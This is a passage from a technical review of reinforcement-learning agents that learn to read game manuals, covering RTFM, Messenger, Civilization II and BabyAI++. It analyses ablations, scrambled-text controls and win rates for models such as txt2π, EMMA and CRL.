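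Guessing also works more often in this game. No letter beats itself, so an agent that ignores the document can rule out the item with the monster's own letter. If both directions of the cycle are equally common, it will win half its games by choosing either of the other two items.

### What the agent doesn't have to learn

The grid and the document use the same words for entities, and Hanjie and colleagues add that each entity has only one name. An agent can therefore connect the two just by noticing that the words match. Replacing "goblin" with a nonsense word in both places before training would make the game no harder. Rock-paper-scissors nearly demonstrates this, since its types are single letters. The agent does have to learn from reward what it means for a monster to belong to the target team and for a modifier to beat an element. RTFM is therefore a demanding test of following cross-references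 but a weak test of entity grounding. In Messenger, where names and symbols don't match, txt2π won far fewer unseen games than Hanjie and colleagues' model.

The templates also make the reading easier. Even the varied wording draws on a short list of sentence patterns, and the paper doesn't mention holding any of them out for evaluation. The agent therefore probably reads the new rules in sentence patterns it saw during training.

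The order of the sentences may matter even more. Dainese and colleagues found that the order is fixed in the version with moving monsters and fixed wording, although Zhong and colleagues describe the statements as randomly ordered. For example, the first sentence always concerns cold monsters and the last always concerns the Star Alliance. An agent can then learn where the weakness of fire monsters appears without having to recognise the word "fire" in the document, though it still has to read the modifier there.

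Dainese and colleagues measured the effect in an easier game with one moving monster and two items, where guessing wins half the time. With fixed wording and a fixed order, txt2π won 99% of its games. When they shuffled the sentences, it won 68%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. With varied wording it won 50%, even in the original order. The simplest version of RTFM has the same fixed wording, so txt2π's 83% there may also depend partly on position. The full game shuffles its sentences, so the 55% on new rules is better evidence of reading than the 83%.

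### The missing comparison

None of these experiments includes an agent trained without the document. The baselines and the cut-down versions of txt2π all receive the full text and differ only in how they combine it with the grid. Their low scores show that this part of the network design matters, but don't directly measure what the text contributes.

Zhong and colleagues address this briefly in their 2022 paper. They removed descriptions from two other environments but not from RTFM because, they said, it isn't solvable without them. The arithmetic supports this, since an agent without the document shouldn't be able to win more than about 25% of games in the simplest version if the game works as described. But if a fault in the generator tended to place the right weapon nearer the agent, for example, the agent could beat 25% without reading anything, and a run without the document would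 reveal it. The danger seems small here, because several models that did receive the document stayed at 23% to 26% after tens of millions of frames, and they would presumably have learned an easy shortcut if there had been one.

### A later model nearly solves the easy version

In *SILG*, Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues (2021) combined RTFM with four other text-based environments and trained one model design on each separately. Their model reuses the two-way layers from txt2π. On the simplest version of RTFM, it won 88.8% of games under new rules, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points. Four runs at about 99% and one at about 49% would produce these numbers, so one agent may again have stopped improving at a win rate of about half.

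Zhong and colleagues then added a recurrent memory, which carries information from one step to the next. The win rate rose to 99.2%, and the standard deviation fell to 0.7. An expert human player won every game. The memory can't have supplied any missing rules, because the document and the current grid already determine the right move. Zhong and colleagues suggest that it helps agents escape poor strategies in which they repeat the same actions. If so, the failed runs in the earlier experiments were probably caused more by unlucky training than by a limit on what the network could read.

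Adding BERT, a pretrained language model, did not improve results in RTFM, perhaps because general knowledge of English is of little use when the allegiances of shamans and goblins change every game. Joining the goal, the inventory and the rules into one string made the results worse. The model learned the cross-references more easily when it received these texts separately, so its 99% result relied slightly on the designers having separated them. The designers reported no results for the harder versions, where the sentence order and wording change.

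## Messenger: separating word statistics from understanding

Messenger's grid contains only symbols, so an agent can't connect it to the manual by matching words, as it can in Read to Fight Monsters. The agent has to learn through play which symbol is the mage. It could do this by counting which words and symbols appear in the same games, without understanding any sentences. It could also guess what a sentence means, act on the guess, and see whether the reward is consistent with it. Hanjie and colleagues designed Messenger so that counting works in some of the training games and is useless in others.

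### The game and its three stages

Messenger has twelve entities, including a dog, a queen and a plane. In each game, three entities serve as the message, the goal and the enemy. The agent has to collect the message and take it to the goal without touching the enemy. According to Nguyen and Lee, the agent receives 0.5 for collecting the message, 1 for then reaching the goal, and −1 for touching the enemy or reaching the goal without the message. Either mistake ends the game.

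Crowd workers wrote the sentences in the manuals, so the wording varies more than it does in Read to Fight Monsters. They sometimes called the plane an "airplane", the enemy a "deadly adversary" and the message a "classified report". Each sentence describes one entity and, except in the easiest stage, how it moves (towards the agent, away from it or not at all).

There are three stages:

- **Stage 1.** Three stationary entities stand two steps from the agent. The agent starts either with the message or without it, and has four steps to reach the goal or the message accordingly.
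- **Stage 2.** The entities can move, and the agent has to collect the message and deliver it within 32 steps. In every training game one entity chases the agent, one flees and one stands still. Test games include other mixtures, such as two chasers.
- **Stage 3.** The grid also contains decoys that look exactly like the message and the goal, and only their movement gives them away.

### Roles that mislead

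An entity that is the message or the goal in a test game never had that role in training. If the dog is the goal in a test game, for example, the agent has met it only as an enemy or as the message. The agent therefore never saw the sentence "the dog is the goal" in training, though it met the dog and the goal separately many times.

This is the same idea as the purple traps, and it makes Messenger a harder test than Read to Fight Monsters, where only the combination of facts was new. In Messenger the individual fact is new too, and the agent's past experience misleads it. For example, an agent that remembers dogs as dangerous will avoid the dog, even though the dog is now the one entity it needs to reach.

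An agent that can move competently but knows nothing about the roles would still win some games by luck. In stage 1 it can walk straight to one of the three entities and be right a third of the time. In stage 2 it has to pick the message out of three entities and then the goal out of the remaining two, so it wins at most one game in six. A much lower score suggests that something is steering the agent towards the wrong entities.

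### When counting words is enough

Hanjie and colleagues divided the training games into two kinds. In multi-combination games, an entity appears with different entities from game to game. In single-combination games, the same entities always appear together.

Suppose that each game had only two entities, and that an agent has watched three multi-combination games. Symbols A and B appeared with a manual about a mage and a dog, A and C with a manual about a mage and a ship, and B and C with a manual about a dog and a ship. These are the numbers of games in which each word and symbol appeared together:

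| | Symbol A | Symbol B | Symbol C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mage" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "dog" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| "ship" | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The largest number in each row identifies the symbol. An agent could fill in this table while standing still, regardless of how the mage or the dog was described.

Now take symbols D and E, which only ever appear together, with a manual about a queen and a thief. After 100 games, "queen" has appeared 100 times with D and 100 times with E, and so has "thief". Counting over more games won't show which symbol is the queen, so the agent has to act. Suppose that according to the manual the queen is the enemy and the thief is the goal, and that the agent walks to D and loses. If it knows what "enemy" means, it can conclude that D is the queen. It can check this by walking to D again in a later game where the queen is the goal.

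An agent that didn't know what "enemy" meant could make two mistakes that cancel out. It could take D for the thief and also believe that it should seek enemies and avoid goals. It would then go to the right symbol in every game with D and E. Messenger prevents this by using the same role words in the multi-combination games, where the agent can learn the names by counting and would soon find out that enemies are bad for it.

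To measure how far counting alone could get, Hanjie and colleagues built an agent that matches sentences to symbols with a naive Bayes model. This model estimates from the training games how often each word appears with each symbol. It then scores a sentence z for a symbol e by treating the words as independent:

log p(z|e) = Σ log p(word|e)

The agent still learns from reward how to play, but it can't use reward to improve the matching. Its win rates in training show how well the control works:

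| Word-count agent | Multi-combination games | Single-combination games |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 97% | 51% |
| Stage 2 | 85% | 22% |

Hanjie and colleagues' model, EMMA, won about equally often in both kinds of game. So it must either have learned some links between words and symbols by acting, or have learned the games without any such links. In the multi-combination games of stage 1, the word-count agent did at least as well as EMMA. A high score on those games alone would therefore show very little about how an agent learned the names.

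The word-count agent's 51% and 22% are somewhat higher than the roughly 33% and 17% that guessing would give. It had probably learned which roles each entity tended to have in training, which is useful in training but harmful in the test games.

### How EMMA matches sentences to symbols

EMMA stands for Entity Mapper with Multi-modal Attention. It begins with BERT, the pretrained language model, which turns each word of a sentence z into a vector tᵢ. EMMA then makes two summaries of the sentence, a key and a value:

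k_z = Σ αᵢW_k tᵢ, v_z = Σ βᵢW_v tᵢ

The network learns the weights α and β separately, and each set adds up to 1. The key can therefore draw mainly on the entity's name and the value mainly on its role.

Each symbol e has a vector of its own, the query q_e, which starts out random. EMMA compares the query with the key of every sentence, and uses the results to mix the values:

x_e = Σ_z softmax(q_e · k_z / √d) v_z

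Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. If the query for the dog's symbol matches the key of "the dog is the goal", then x_e consists mostly of that sentence's value. EMMA places x_e at the dog's position on the grid, and a convolutional network chooses an action from the last few grids. EMMA gets no labels matching sentences to symbols. When a mismatch leads to a loss, training adjusts the queries and keys along with the rest of the model.

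This design makes roles difficult to memorise. The later layers receive x_e instead of the symbol, so they can learn to avoid the dog's symbol itself only if the value vector encodes the dog's name as well as its role.

Hanjie and colleagues compared EMMA with several other agents besides the word-count one. One received a vector of numbers identifying the game instead of the manual, so it could learn habits for each game but had no words whose meaning could carry over to a new one. Another received the average of the manual's sentence vectors. Averaging blurs which character has which role, the information that matters most, because a manual in which the dog is the enemy and the queen is the goal uses the same words as one with the roles reversed. A third agent, the oracle, received the correct match between sentences and symbols and only had to learn what to do with it. Hanjie and colleagues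 also trained txt2π, the model that did well on the simplest version of Read to Fight Monsters.

### Results on unseen games

EMMA had a win rate about 40% higher than the baselines on unseen games. The table gives the percentage of games won by EMMA, the oracle and txt2π, with random play and the estimates for guessing for comparison:

| Agent | Stage 1, training | Stage 1, unseen | Stage 2, training | Stage 2, unseen |
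|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 88 | 85 | 95 | 85 |
| Oracle | – | 97 | – | 87 |
| txt2π | 98 | 2.5 | 94 | 0.3 |
| Random actions | – | 7.8 | – | 2.1 |
| Walking to entities chosen at random (calculated) | 33 | 33 | 17 | 17 |

(The comparison table in Nguyen and Lee's paper gives 88, 95 and 22 for EMMA in the three stages, but these are its win rates in training.)

EMMA's score of 85% is good evidence that it reads the manuals. An agent that used each manual as a label would have had no stored response to the new ones, and an agent that relied on remembered roles would have gone to the wrong entities. In stage 2, EMMA came within two points of the oracle, so matching sentences to the wrong symbols can explain at most a small share of its losses. Nguyen and Lee found that the game sometimes registers a collision between entities in different cells, so an agent could lose even if it had read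 everything correctly.

txt2π had the highest training score in stage 1 and did worse than random actions on unseen games. Random actions are a very low bar here. Four random steps, with standing still as one of the options, reach a given square two steps away in a straight line about 8% of the time, which agrees well with the measured 7.8%. But txt2π could clearly walk to an entity, or it wouldn't have won 98% of its training games. If it had simply failed to understand the new manuals and picked entities at random, it would have won about a third of the stage 1 games. It won one in forty.

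The most likely explanation is that txt2π had memorised roles. In this split, the entity it needed had always had a different role in training, so an agent acting on memory would choose wrongly nearly every time. An agent that froze in unfamiliar situations would also score close to zero, so the win rate alone isn't enough to tell the two apart. Freezing seems less plausible because only the roles had changed, while the symbols and layout were familiar. Counting how often txt2π lost by touching the wrong entity and how often it ran out of time would show which explanation is right.

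By contrast, txt2π scored 83% on new rules in Read to Fight Monsters. That game's assignments were random, so there were no usual roles to memorise, and txt2π could match words directly. The same network can apparently read or memorise, depending on which the training games make easier.

### Editing the manual

Hanjie and colleagues also changed the manuals given to the trained EMMA agent in stage 2, where it normally won 85% of unseen games:

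| Change to the manual | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| An extra sentence | 78% |
| Unseen synonyms for entity names | 75% |
| One sentence deleted | 33% |

The extra sentence reduced performance only slightly, which is consistent with each symbol attending mainly to the sentence that names it. The result for synonyms is probably due in large part to BERT, which had learned from other text that "hound" and "dog" are used in similar ways. Synonyms alone couldn't rule out label use, but the roles here were also new, so the agent couldn't succeed by repeating behaviour it had learned for those labels.

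Deleting a sentence had by far the largest effect, so EMMA evidently relies on the individual sentences. A person who read that the dog was the enemy and the queen had the message could work out that the remaining entity was the goal, but EMMA mostly failed to do this. Its attention mechanism may explain why. The softmax weights always add up to 1, so a symbol with no sentence of its own still receives a mixture of the other sentences. If the goal's sentence is missing, the goal's representation may therefore resemble that of an enemy or a second message. The training manuals described every entity, so EMMA never encountered a missing sentence during training.

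None of these three changes gives an entity a false role. A more direct test of the agent's reliance on the text would have been to tell it that the enemy was the goal and see whether it walked to the enemy.

Negation is another useful test, because "the dog is not the enemy" differs from its opposite by one word. An agent that only picks out "dog" and "enemy" will conclude that the dog is the enemy. Hanjie and colleagues also tried negated descriptions, but the results varied so much that they are weak evidence either way about whether EMMA handles "not" reliably.

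### Two planes at once

In stage 2, an agent can win without matching any description of movement to what it sees. If the manual describes a fleeing plane that has the message, the word "plane" is enough to find the right symbol. Nguyen and Lee point out that the agent still benefits from knowing that the plane will flee, but it can also learn this by watching. EMMA's 85% is therefore evidence that it learned the names, but not much evidence about whether it learned phrases such as "heading closer".

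Stage 3 removes the shortcut. The grid contains five entities: the message, the goal, an enemy, and two more enemies that share the symbols and names of the message and the goal. For example, there might be two planes, one fleeing with the message and one chasing the agent. The manual has six sentences, one for each entity and one about an entity that isn't on the grid. The sixth uses the first enemy's name but describes a different movement and a harmless role. An agent that goes by names alone therefore finds two conflicting sentences for every symbol.

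In stage 3, EMMA won 22% of its training games and 10% of unseen games, while the oracle won 80% of unseen games. The oracle faced the same enemies on the same crowded grid, so most of EMMA's losses must come from failing to work out which sentence described which entity.

By a rough calculation, an agent that relied on names alone would win at most 25% of its games, and fewer if a chaser caught it. It would know that one of the two planes has the message and that one of the two ships is the goal, but it couldn't use movement to tell the members of a pair apart, so it would have to guess correctly twice (½ × ½). EMMA's 22% in training is just below this limit. An agent that couldn't read at all could still learn that the entity without a double is always an enemy. It would also have to guess which pair has the message, so it would win at most 12.5%.

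EMMA's 10% win rate on unseen games is below both limits, so it can't show on its own that EMMA still matched names correctly in stage 3. The evidence for that is EMMA's success in the earlier stages and its attention weights, which Hanjie and colleagues also examined.

The model's structure helps explain the failure. EMMA's query depends only on an entity's symbol, so both planes receive the same vector, a mixture of the sentence about the messenger and the sentence about the enemy. The later layers would have to work out from this mixture that fleeing goes with the message and chasing with the enemy, then compare several grids to see which plane is fleeing and which is chasing. This may be possible to learn, but a reward at the end of a game the agent usually loses gives little help. The structure is only part of the explanation, because Nguyen and Lee's world-model agent includes each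 entity's movement in the query and still wins only about 35% of unseen games.

### Penalising what an agent remembers about an entity

If memorised roles are the main obstacle, one remedy is to train the agent to discard information about an entity's identity once it has found the entity's role. Peng and colleagues try this in their method, conceptual reinforcement learning (CRL).

The network first uses the entity to look up relevant text, as EMMA does, and produces a vector that Peng and colleagues call a concept, which might represent something like "enemy". Further rounds of attention can build on earlier concepts. In Read to Fight Monsters, for example, the network has to identify the fire goblin as the target before it can determine whether a fanatical sword is useful. The network then replaces each entity on the grid with its concepts, and the policy uses those to choose an action.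 No one labels the concepts, so training determines whether any of them corresponds to "enemy".

The training objective adds two penalties to the usual reinforcement-learning loss:

L = L_RL + α₁L_CLUB + α₂L_VIB

L_CLUB penalises information that the concept c carries about the entity e. If the concept for the dog is always different from the concept for the queen, someone who saw only the concepts could tell which entity was which, and the policy could learn habits about dogs. The quantity to reduce is the mutual information I(e; c), which is hard to calculate for a neural network. *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) supplies an upper bound that is easier to estimate:

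I_CLUB(e; c) = E[log p(c|e)] over real pairs − E[log p(c|e)] over shuffled pairs

A real pair is an entity with its own concept, and a shuffled pair is an entity with a concept drawn independently. If the concepts are unrelated to the entities, shuffling makes no difference and the bound is zero. The bound can't fall below the true mutual information because the gap between them is the average over c of log p(c) − E_e[log p(c|e)]. This gap can't be negative, since p(c) is the average of p(c|e) over entities and the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. Peng and colleagues have to estimate p(c|e) with a small network, so in practice the guarantee holds only as far as the estimate is accurate.

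Suppose there are two equally common entities, a dog and a queen, and the concept is either "enemy" or "goal". If each entity is the enemy half the time, the penalty is zero. If the dog is the enemy in 90% of games and the queen in 10%, the average of log₂ p(c|e) is −0.47 for real pairs and −1.74 for shuffled ones. The penalty is then 1.27 bits, while the true mutual information is 0.53 bits.

The second case also shows a difficulty with the method. Its concepts are entirely correct, and the penalty is positive only because dogs were enemies more often. Messenger's training games contain imbalances of this kind because the split keeps entities out of some roles. An agent therefore can't bring the penalty to zero without getting some roles wrong, so the weight α₁ has to be small enough that the reward still keeps the roles correct. The penalty can usefully remove only the extra information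 about identity that the policy doesn't need to choose an action.

L_VIB limits how much of the text reaches the concept. The network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each component of the concept, and draws the component at random from that distribution. The penalty per component is the divergence from a standard normal distribution:

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the component is pure noise and carries no information from the text. The agent retains information from the manual only if the reward it adds outweighs the penalty. The penalty should remove incidental differences in wording, but it would also favour ignoring the manual in a game where the text did little to increase reward.

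### What the penalties achieved

Peng and colleagues trained CRL and EMMA from scratch on each stage of Messenger, for 30 million steps, and report these win rates:

| | EMMA, training | EMMA, unseen | CRL, training | CRL, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 98 ± 2.1 | 85 ± 1.4 | 98 ± 1 | 88 ± 2.5 |
| Stage 2 | 96 ± 2 | 45 ± 12 | 98 ± 2 | 76 ± 5 |
| Stage 3 | 19 ± 2.9 | 10 ± 0.8 | 43 ± 5 | 32 ± 1.9 |

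The stage 2 result is the most informative. The two agents did almost equally well in training, but CRL lost 22 points on unseen games and EMMA lost 51. One would expect this if CRL had become less dependent on remembered roles. Nguyen and Lee offer the same explanation for CRL outperforming their own agent in stage 2, but they didn't test it.

However, CRL did not beat EMMA's best result. In Hanjie and colleagues' experiments, EMMA won 85% of unseen stage 2 games after a curriculum that began with stage 1. Without a curriculum, it won 45% in the comparison with CRL. Stage 1 has no movement, so the agent can concentrate on names and roles. Starting with easier games therefore seems to have helped EMMA at least as much as the penalties helped CRL. Combining the two might work better still, but the comparison doesn't include a combined method.

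In stage 3, CRL's 32% is above the 25% limit for an agent that uses only names, so CRL probably used movement. It could have done so without matching the phrases in the manual to what it saw. If fleeing entities were harmless more often than chasing ones, an agent could gain a few points just by avoiding chasers.

The best evidence that the penalties themselves matter is an ablation in which Peng and colleagues trained the same network without either penalty. Its performance fell to roughly that of the earlier methods, with the clearest loss in unseen games. They present this result as learning curves without final figures, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

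On the simplest version of Read to Fight Monsters, CRL won 93 ± 3% of games after 30 million steps, against 84 ± 20% for txt2π after 100 million. When Peng and colleagues moved the trained agents directly to harder versions and continued training, CRL reached 86% on the full game and txt2π reached 40%. CRL won only 16% of full games when trained on them from scratch, so, like txt2π, it needed the easier game first. The txt2π win rates match those Zhong and colleagues reported for training rules, which suggests that the comparison measures how quickly agents learn rather than how well they handle held-out rules.

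Peng and colleagues consider two concepts the right number for Read to Fight Monsters, one for monsters (target or decoy) and one for weapons (useful or useless). A network limited to one concept did clearly worse, while using three or four slowed training only slightly. When they plotted 1,000 of the learned vectors in two dimensions, the vectors formed four clusters matching these categories, and different entities with the same role fell into the same cluster.

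Read to Fight Monsters has no habitual roles to unlearn, so CRL's advantage there must have another source. Most likely, a policy that handles four categories has less to learn than one that must treat every goblin, jaguar and lynx separately.

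## Agents trained with no text or scrambled text

EMMA won far fewer games of Messenger when its manual lacked a sentence, but part of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar input. A retraining ablation avoids this problem by training one agent with the text and another without it, giving both the same amount of practice, and comparing their scores.

The difference between the scores estimates how much the text helps, but it compares the agents that training happened to produce, not the best possible agents. A text can help an agent learn faster even if the agent could eventually manage without it. In several of the experiments below, the rules never change, so faster learning is the main benefit a description could bring.

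### What scrambling leaves intact

An agent without text often has a smaller network, since it doesn't need the part that processes words, and it may do worse for that reason alone. Nonsense input can also affect learning, for example by making the agent try more things early on. Some experimenters therefore train another agent on scrambled text, which keeps the network the same size and can keep the same words at the same frequencies.

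The amount of information that scrambling removes depends on the method and the text. Shuffling the words of "blue tiles are traps" removes almost nothing in a room with one trap colour, because the agent needs only the word "blue". If the manual also contains "red tiles are sticky", shuffling all the words together hides which colour goes with which type. Hashing replaces each text with a random code, the same one each time the text appears, so an agent can't read a hashed manual but can still recognise one it has seen before.

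### Civilization II with a shuffled manual

Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2012), in *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, compared their program for playing Civilization II with versions that had no text and one that had a shuffled manual. In this strategy game, players build cities, develop technologies and raise armies. The program controlled an average of about 18 units, each with about 15 possible actions, which gives around 10²¹ combinations of actions per step.

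The program chose its moves by Monte-Carlo search. Before each real step, it played 500 simulated games from the current position, each 20 steps long, and measured success as the ratio of its own score to its opponent's. From these results it learned a function Q(s, a), which estimates the outcome of taking action a in state s, and it used Q to steer later simulations towards promising actions. It then made the move with the best average result and started learning from scratch at the next step.

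500 simulations is very few for a game of this size, so a manual could help by pointing to actions worth trying. The official manual has 2,083 sentences. For each possible action, the network picks one sentence y from the manual d with probability

p(y | s, a, d) ∝ exp(u · φ(y, s, a, d))

The network labels each word of the chosen sentence as describing an action, describing a state, or background. Q is a weighted sum of the features in φ, which combine the labelled words with attributes of the state and the action, and u contains the learned weights. The game score is the network's only feedback about what the words mean. If irrigating tends to raise the score when the chosen sentence contains "irrigate", for example, the network can learn to link the word to the action.

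Branavan and colleagues ran 200 games with each version against the game's built-in opponent and counted only wins within 100 steps:

| Version | Games won | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Game features only, linear model | 17.3% | 2.7 |
| Larger model, no text | 26.1% | 3.1 |
| Full model, manual with its words shuffled | 40.3% | 3.4 |
| Full model, real manual | 53.7% | 3.5 |

The real manual adds 27.6 points to the best result without text, and the shuffled manual adds 14.2. So about half of the gain (51%, plus or minus roughly 15 percentage points based on the standard errors) remains when the sentences no longer make sense. The real manual still beats the shuffled one by 13.4 points, with a standard error of about 5, so word order very probably helped.

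Part of the remaining half may come from the network's structure. The full model has a hidden unit for every sentence, and each sentence gives it another way to group states and actions. Even arbitrary groups can help a network fit a complicated function. Branavan and colleagues included the shuffled manual to control for this.

Some useful information may also have survived the shuffling. The shuffled manual contains the same words as the original, though Branavan and colleagues treat it as containing no textual information. Of these words, 135 also appear as labels inside the game, and some of the network's features detect such matches. A shuffled sentence containing "irrigate" would still match the action of that name. These matches probably don't explain much, since the program won 49.0% of its games with the real manual when the researchers removed them. If the shuffled text did not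 itself hurt performance, the manual's meaning contributed between 13 and 28 points.

The real manual didn't always give the program an advantage over a shuffled one. When Branavan and colleagues removed all information about grammatical structure from the word-labelling step, the program won 39.6% of its games, about as many as with the shuffled manual. When they removed only the information about which other word each word depends on, it won 33.0%. A version that picked relevant sentences but didn't label their words won 46.7%. The program therefore needed a reasonably good analysis of the sentences to do much better with the real manual than with the shuffled one.

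The manual helped mostly at the start. The program won 53.3% of its games when it used the text for only the first 50 steps and the best text-free model played the rest, practically the same as with the manual throughout. The manual is for beginners, so it covers the opening in more detail. To test whether the network picked relevant sentences, Branavan and colleagues mixed the manual with an equal number of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The network chose sentences from the manual 94.2% of the time during the first 25 steps, but only 71.8% of the time over the whole game.

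This pattern fits a program that uses the manual's content early on. But early decisions matter most in a game that the program has to win within 100 steps, so a larger network might also help most at that stage. A run with the shuffled manual for only the first 50 steps would have helped separate the two explanations.

The experiment used one game and had no held-out rules. Every game began from the same position with the same manual, and because the program relearned everything at each step, there was no division into training and testing. Since the manual never changed, it also gave no information about which rules applied in a particular game. With enough practice, a player without it could in principle do as well, so the gain measures how much the manual helped a program limited to 500 simulations per step. Some of the gain may also have come from following the manual's advice, such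 as building cities on grassland beside a river.

### Faster learning and the same final score

Narasimhan and colleagues studied more directly how text affects the speed of learning. They trained an agent on one set of games and then let it continue learning on another, with different objects and new descriptions. Crowd workers wrote the descriptions after watching videos of the games, explaining how each object moved and what happened when the player met it. No object symbol appeared in both sets, so what the agent had learned about words could help it in the new games, but what it had learned about particular symbols could not.

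The agent plans with a value-iteration network. Ordinary value iteration estimates how good each state is by repeating two calculations:

Qₙ₊₁(s, a) = Σ T(s′|s, a)[R(s′) + γVₙ(s′)], Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over a of Qₙ₊₁(s, a)

The sum is over the possible next states s′. Suppose touching a friendly object earns a reward. After one pass, the squares next to the object have a high value. After two, the squares two moves away do too, and so on. The agent can then move towards squares with higher values.

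Value iteration needs the transition function T and the reward function R, which the agent doesn't know. The value-iteration network replaces them with two small convolutional networks and learns both from reward. It usually worked best with one or three passes. A second network, which did no explicit planning, added its own estimate of each action's value.

With descriptions, each object's square on the grid contains two vectors, [v_o; v_z]. The network learns v_o for the object's symbol and computes v_z from its description. Without descriptions, the square contains only v_o. In a new game, v_o starts out random, but an agent that has learned the relevant words can immediately tell from v_z that an unfamiliar object is dangerous.

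Narasimhan and colleagues report the average reward in the new games over all of learning, over the first 50,000 steps, and after learning had levelled off. The table shows results for the best version of the planning agent without text, then the best version with text. In Friends & Enemies, the player has to meet friendly objects and avoid hostile ones, and in the new version the objects move faster.

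| New game | Whole period | First 50,000 steps | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends & Enemies, faster version | 1.14 → 1.32 | 0.12 → 0.70 | 1.49 → 1.50 |
| Freeway | 0.59 → 0.73 | −0.32 → −0.01 | 0.85 → 0.85 |
| Boulderchase | 9.84 → 11.17 | 3.77 → 5.37 | 12.22 → 12.08 |

In all three cases the text helped at the start but made almost no difference by the end, as one would expect if the agent can eventually learn the same information by playing. An experimenter who looked only at the final scores would conclude that the text was useless, even though it would have seemed very valuable after 50,000 steps.

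The advantage of text on Freeway is less certain than it looks in the table, because the best agent with text used three planning passes and the best agent without text used only one. With a single pass, the agent with text averaged 0.63 and the agent without text averaged 0.59, and the results without text varied widely between runs. The Boulderchase result is more convincing, since both agents used three passes and the gap between them is more than twice either agent's standard deviation.

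Narasimhan and colleagues also replaced the network that reads the words in order with a simple average of the word vectors. The average is the same for any word order, so this works like shuffling the words within each description. On Freeway and Boulderchase, the averaged text helped little or not at all compared with no text (0.57 and at best 10.09). On the faster Friends & Enemies, it did slightly better than reading in order. The old and new descriptions used the same vocabulary for Friends & Enemies, but less than a fifth of the words overlapped for the other two games. Word order may matter more when many of the words are new, but three pairs of games are too few to be sure.

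When the agent learned twenty variants of Friends & Enemies at once, its average reward was 1.37 with text and 1.35 without, and its final reward was 1.62 with text and 1.61 without. The agent probably met each kind of object often enough to link its symbol to its behaviour. Removing the symbols' own vectors and keeping only the text reduced reward much more, lowering the final reward on the faster version of the game from 1.50 to 1.11. The descriptions therefore couldn't replace what the agent learned about each object by playing.

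The best evidence that this agent had learned something about the meaning of the text comes from changing a description after training. Narasimhan and colleagues placed an object the agent had never encountered on the grid and plotted the value that the planning network assigned to each square. Compared with no description, a friendly description raised the value of the object's square and a hostile one lowered it. The object and its position stayed the same, so the text must have caused the change.

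This is still a fairly easy form of reading, because the designers had already matched each description to its object, and a single word for "friend" or "enemy" might be enough to shift the values. The maps are also only one illustration, with no count of how often the agent then acted correctly. But they are better evidence that the agent used the text than the reward curves are, because the study had no agent trained on scrambled descriptions.

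### A recent comparison with a pretrained model

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, made a similar comparison with a much larger network. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a pretrained model that takes images and text, to play four games by reinforcement learning, with or without the rules in its prompt. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the model largely failed to improve without the rules. It also did better with the rules in FrozenLake and 2048, but worse with them in Minesweeper, possibly because the numbers on the board already give constant feedback.

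The rules of each game never changed, so, as in Civilization II, a benefit from the text doesn't show that the model could follow different rules. The model had probably also met these well-known games in its original training, so the rules might mainly have reminded it which game it was playing. According to Meng and colleagues, a model without the rules also has to discover which actions are valid, which is a separate problem from understanding how boxes move. They report no run with scrambled rules. They found that showing the model its last few moves and their results nearly made up for the missing rules in FrozenLake and 2048. In those games, it could apparently learn much the same things by acting.

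### BabyAI++, where the rules change

In BabyAI++, the benchmark on which the tile room is based, the rules change between episodes, so a description can do more than speed up learning. Cao and colleagues trained one agent without text and three with descriptions. The first of the three joined a summary of the text to its summary of the grid. The second used FiLM, in which the text rescales the features of the whole grid. The third used attention to give each square its own mixture of the sentences, so it could apply the sentence about green to the green tiles.

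On the easy level, the agent had to reach a red ball. In training, blue tiles could be traps or sticky, and green tiles could be slippery or sticky. (Here a sticky tile takes three actions to leave, and a slippery one uses up only half the usual time.) Testing allowed every pairing, including green traps and slippery blue tiles. If the game assigned the types evenly, roughly half of the test rooms contained a new pair. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes on this level and on a harder one, PutNextLocal:

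| Agent | Easy level, training | Easy level, test | PutNextLocal, training | PutNextLocal, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 95.8 | 93.7 | 46.1 | 52.1 |
| Joined summaries | 96.4 | 92.3 | 42.7 | 45.9 |
| FiLM | 98.6 | 85.5 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| Attention | 97.5 | 94.2 | 65.4 | 68.3 |

On the easy level, the attention agent beat the agent without text by half a point in testing, well within the margin of error. The agent without text already succeeded 93.7% of the time, so reading the text could have added at most 6.3 points. That agent probably walked around most of the coloured tiles, or rarely needed to cross them.

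FiLM had the best training score on the easy level and by far the worst test score. If it had ignored the text, it would probably have done about as well as the agent without text, which scored about 94%. So the text must have influenced its behaviour, apparently for the worse. Cao and colleagues suggest that FiLM memorised the training sentences instead of learning what the individual words meant. If so, it would have had no reliable response to "green tiles are traps".

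Another possible explanation is that FiLM read the sentence about blue tiles correctly and learned to ignore the one about green. Only blue tiles could be traps in training, so the sentence about blue was enough to tell whether a room contained any traps. In that case, FiLM would have walked into green traps during testing. But stepping on a trap ends the episode at once, and FiLM's average episode lengthened from 6.8 steps to 13.1 in testing, so it must often have hesitated, wandered or taken long detours. The longer episodes fit memorisation somewhat better, although both could have happened.

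In PutNextLocal, the agent has to put one object next to another in a room with distracting objects, and some tiles swap its left and right turns. The task takes more steps, and an unexpected turn can take the agent well off course. The attention agent succeeded in 68.3% of test episodes, 16 percentage points more than the agent without text. The agent given joined summaries did worse than the one without text, so the benefit depended on whether the network could connect each sentence to the right tiles.

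These scores don't show how well the attention agent handled the new pairs, because the test also included familiar ones. The agent without text scored six points higher in testing than in training, so the test rooms were probably a little easier. The attention agent also had extra layers as well as extra text.

Cao and colleagues did run a control for the effects of extra layers, but with FiLM on a middle level. They retrained it on three kinds of nonsense and compared the results with real descriptions:

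| Text during training | Success in training | Success in testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 84.6% |
| Lorem ipsum | 93.2% | 83.9% |
| Random irrelevant words | 93.2% | 82.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled in every episode | 92.5% | 84.2% |
| Real descriptions | 94.1% | 85.5% |

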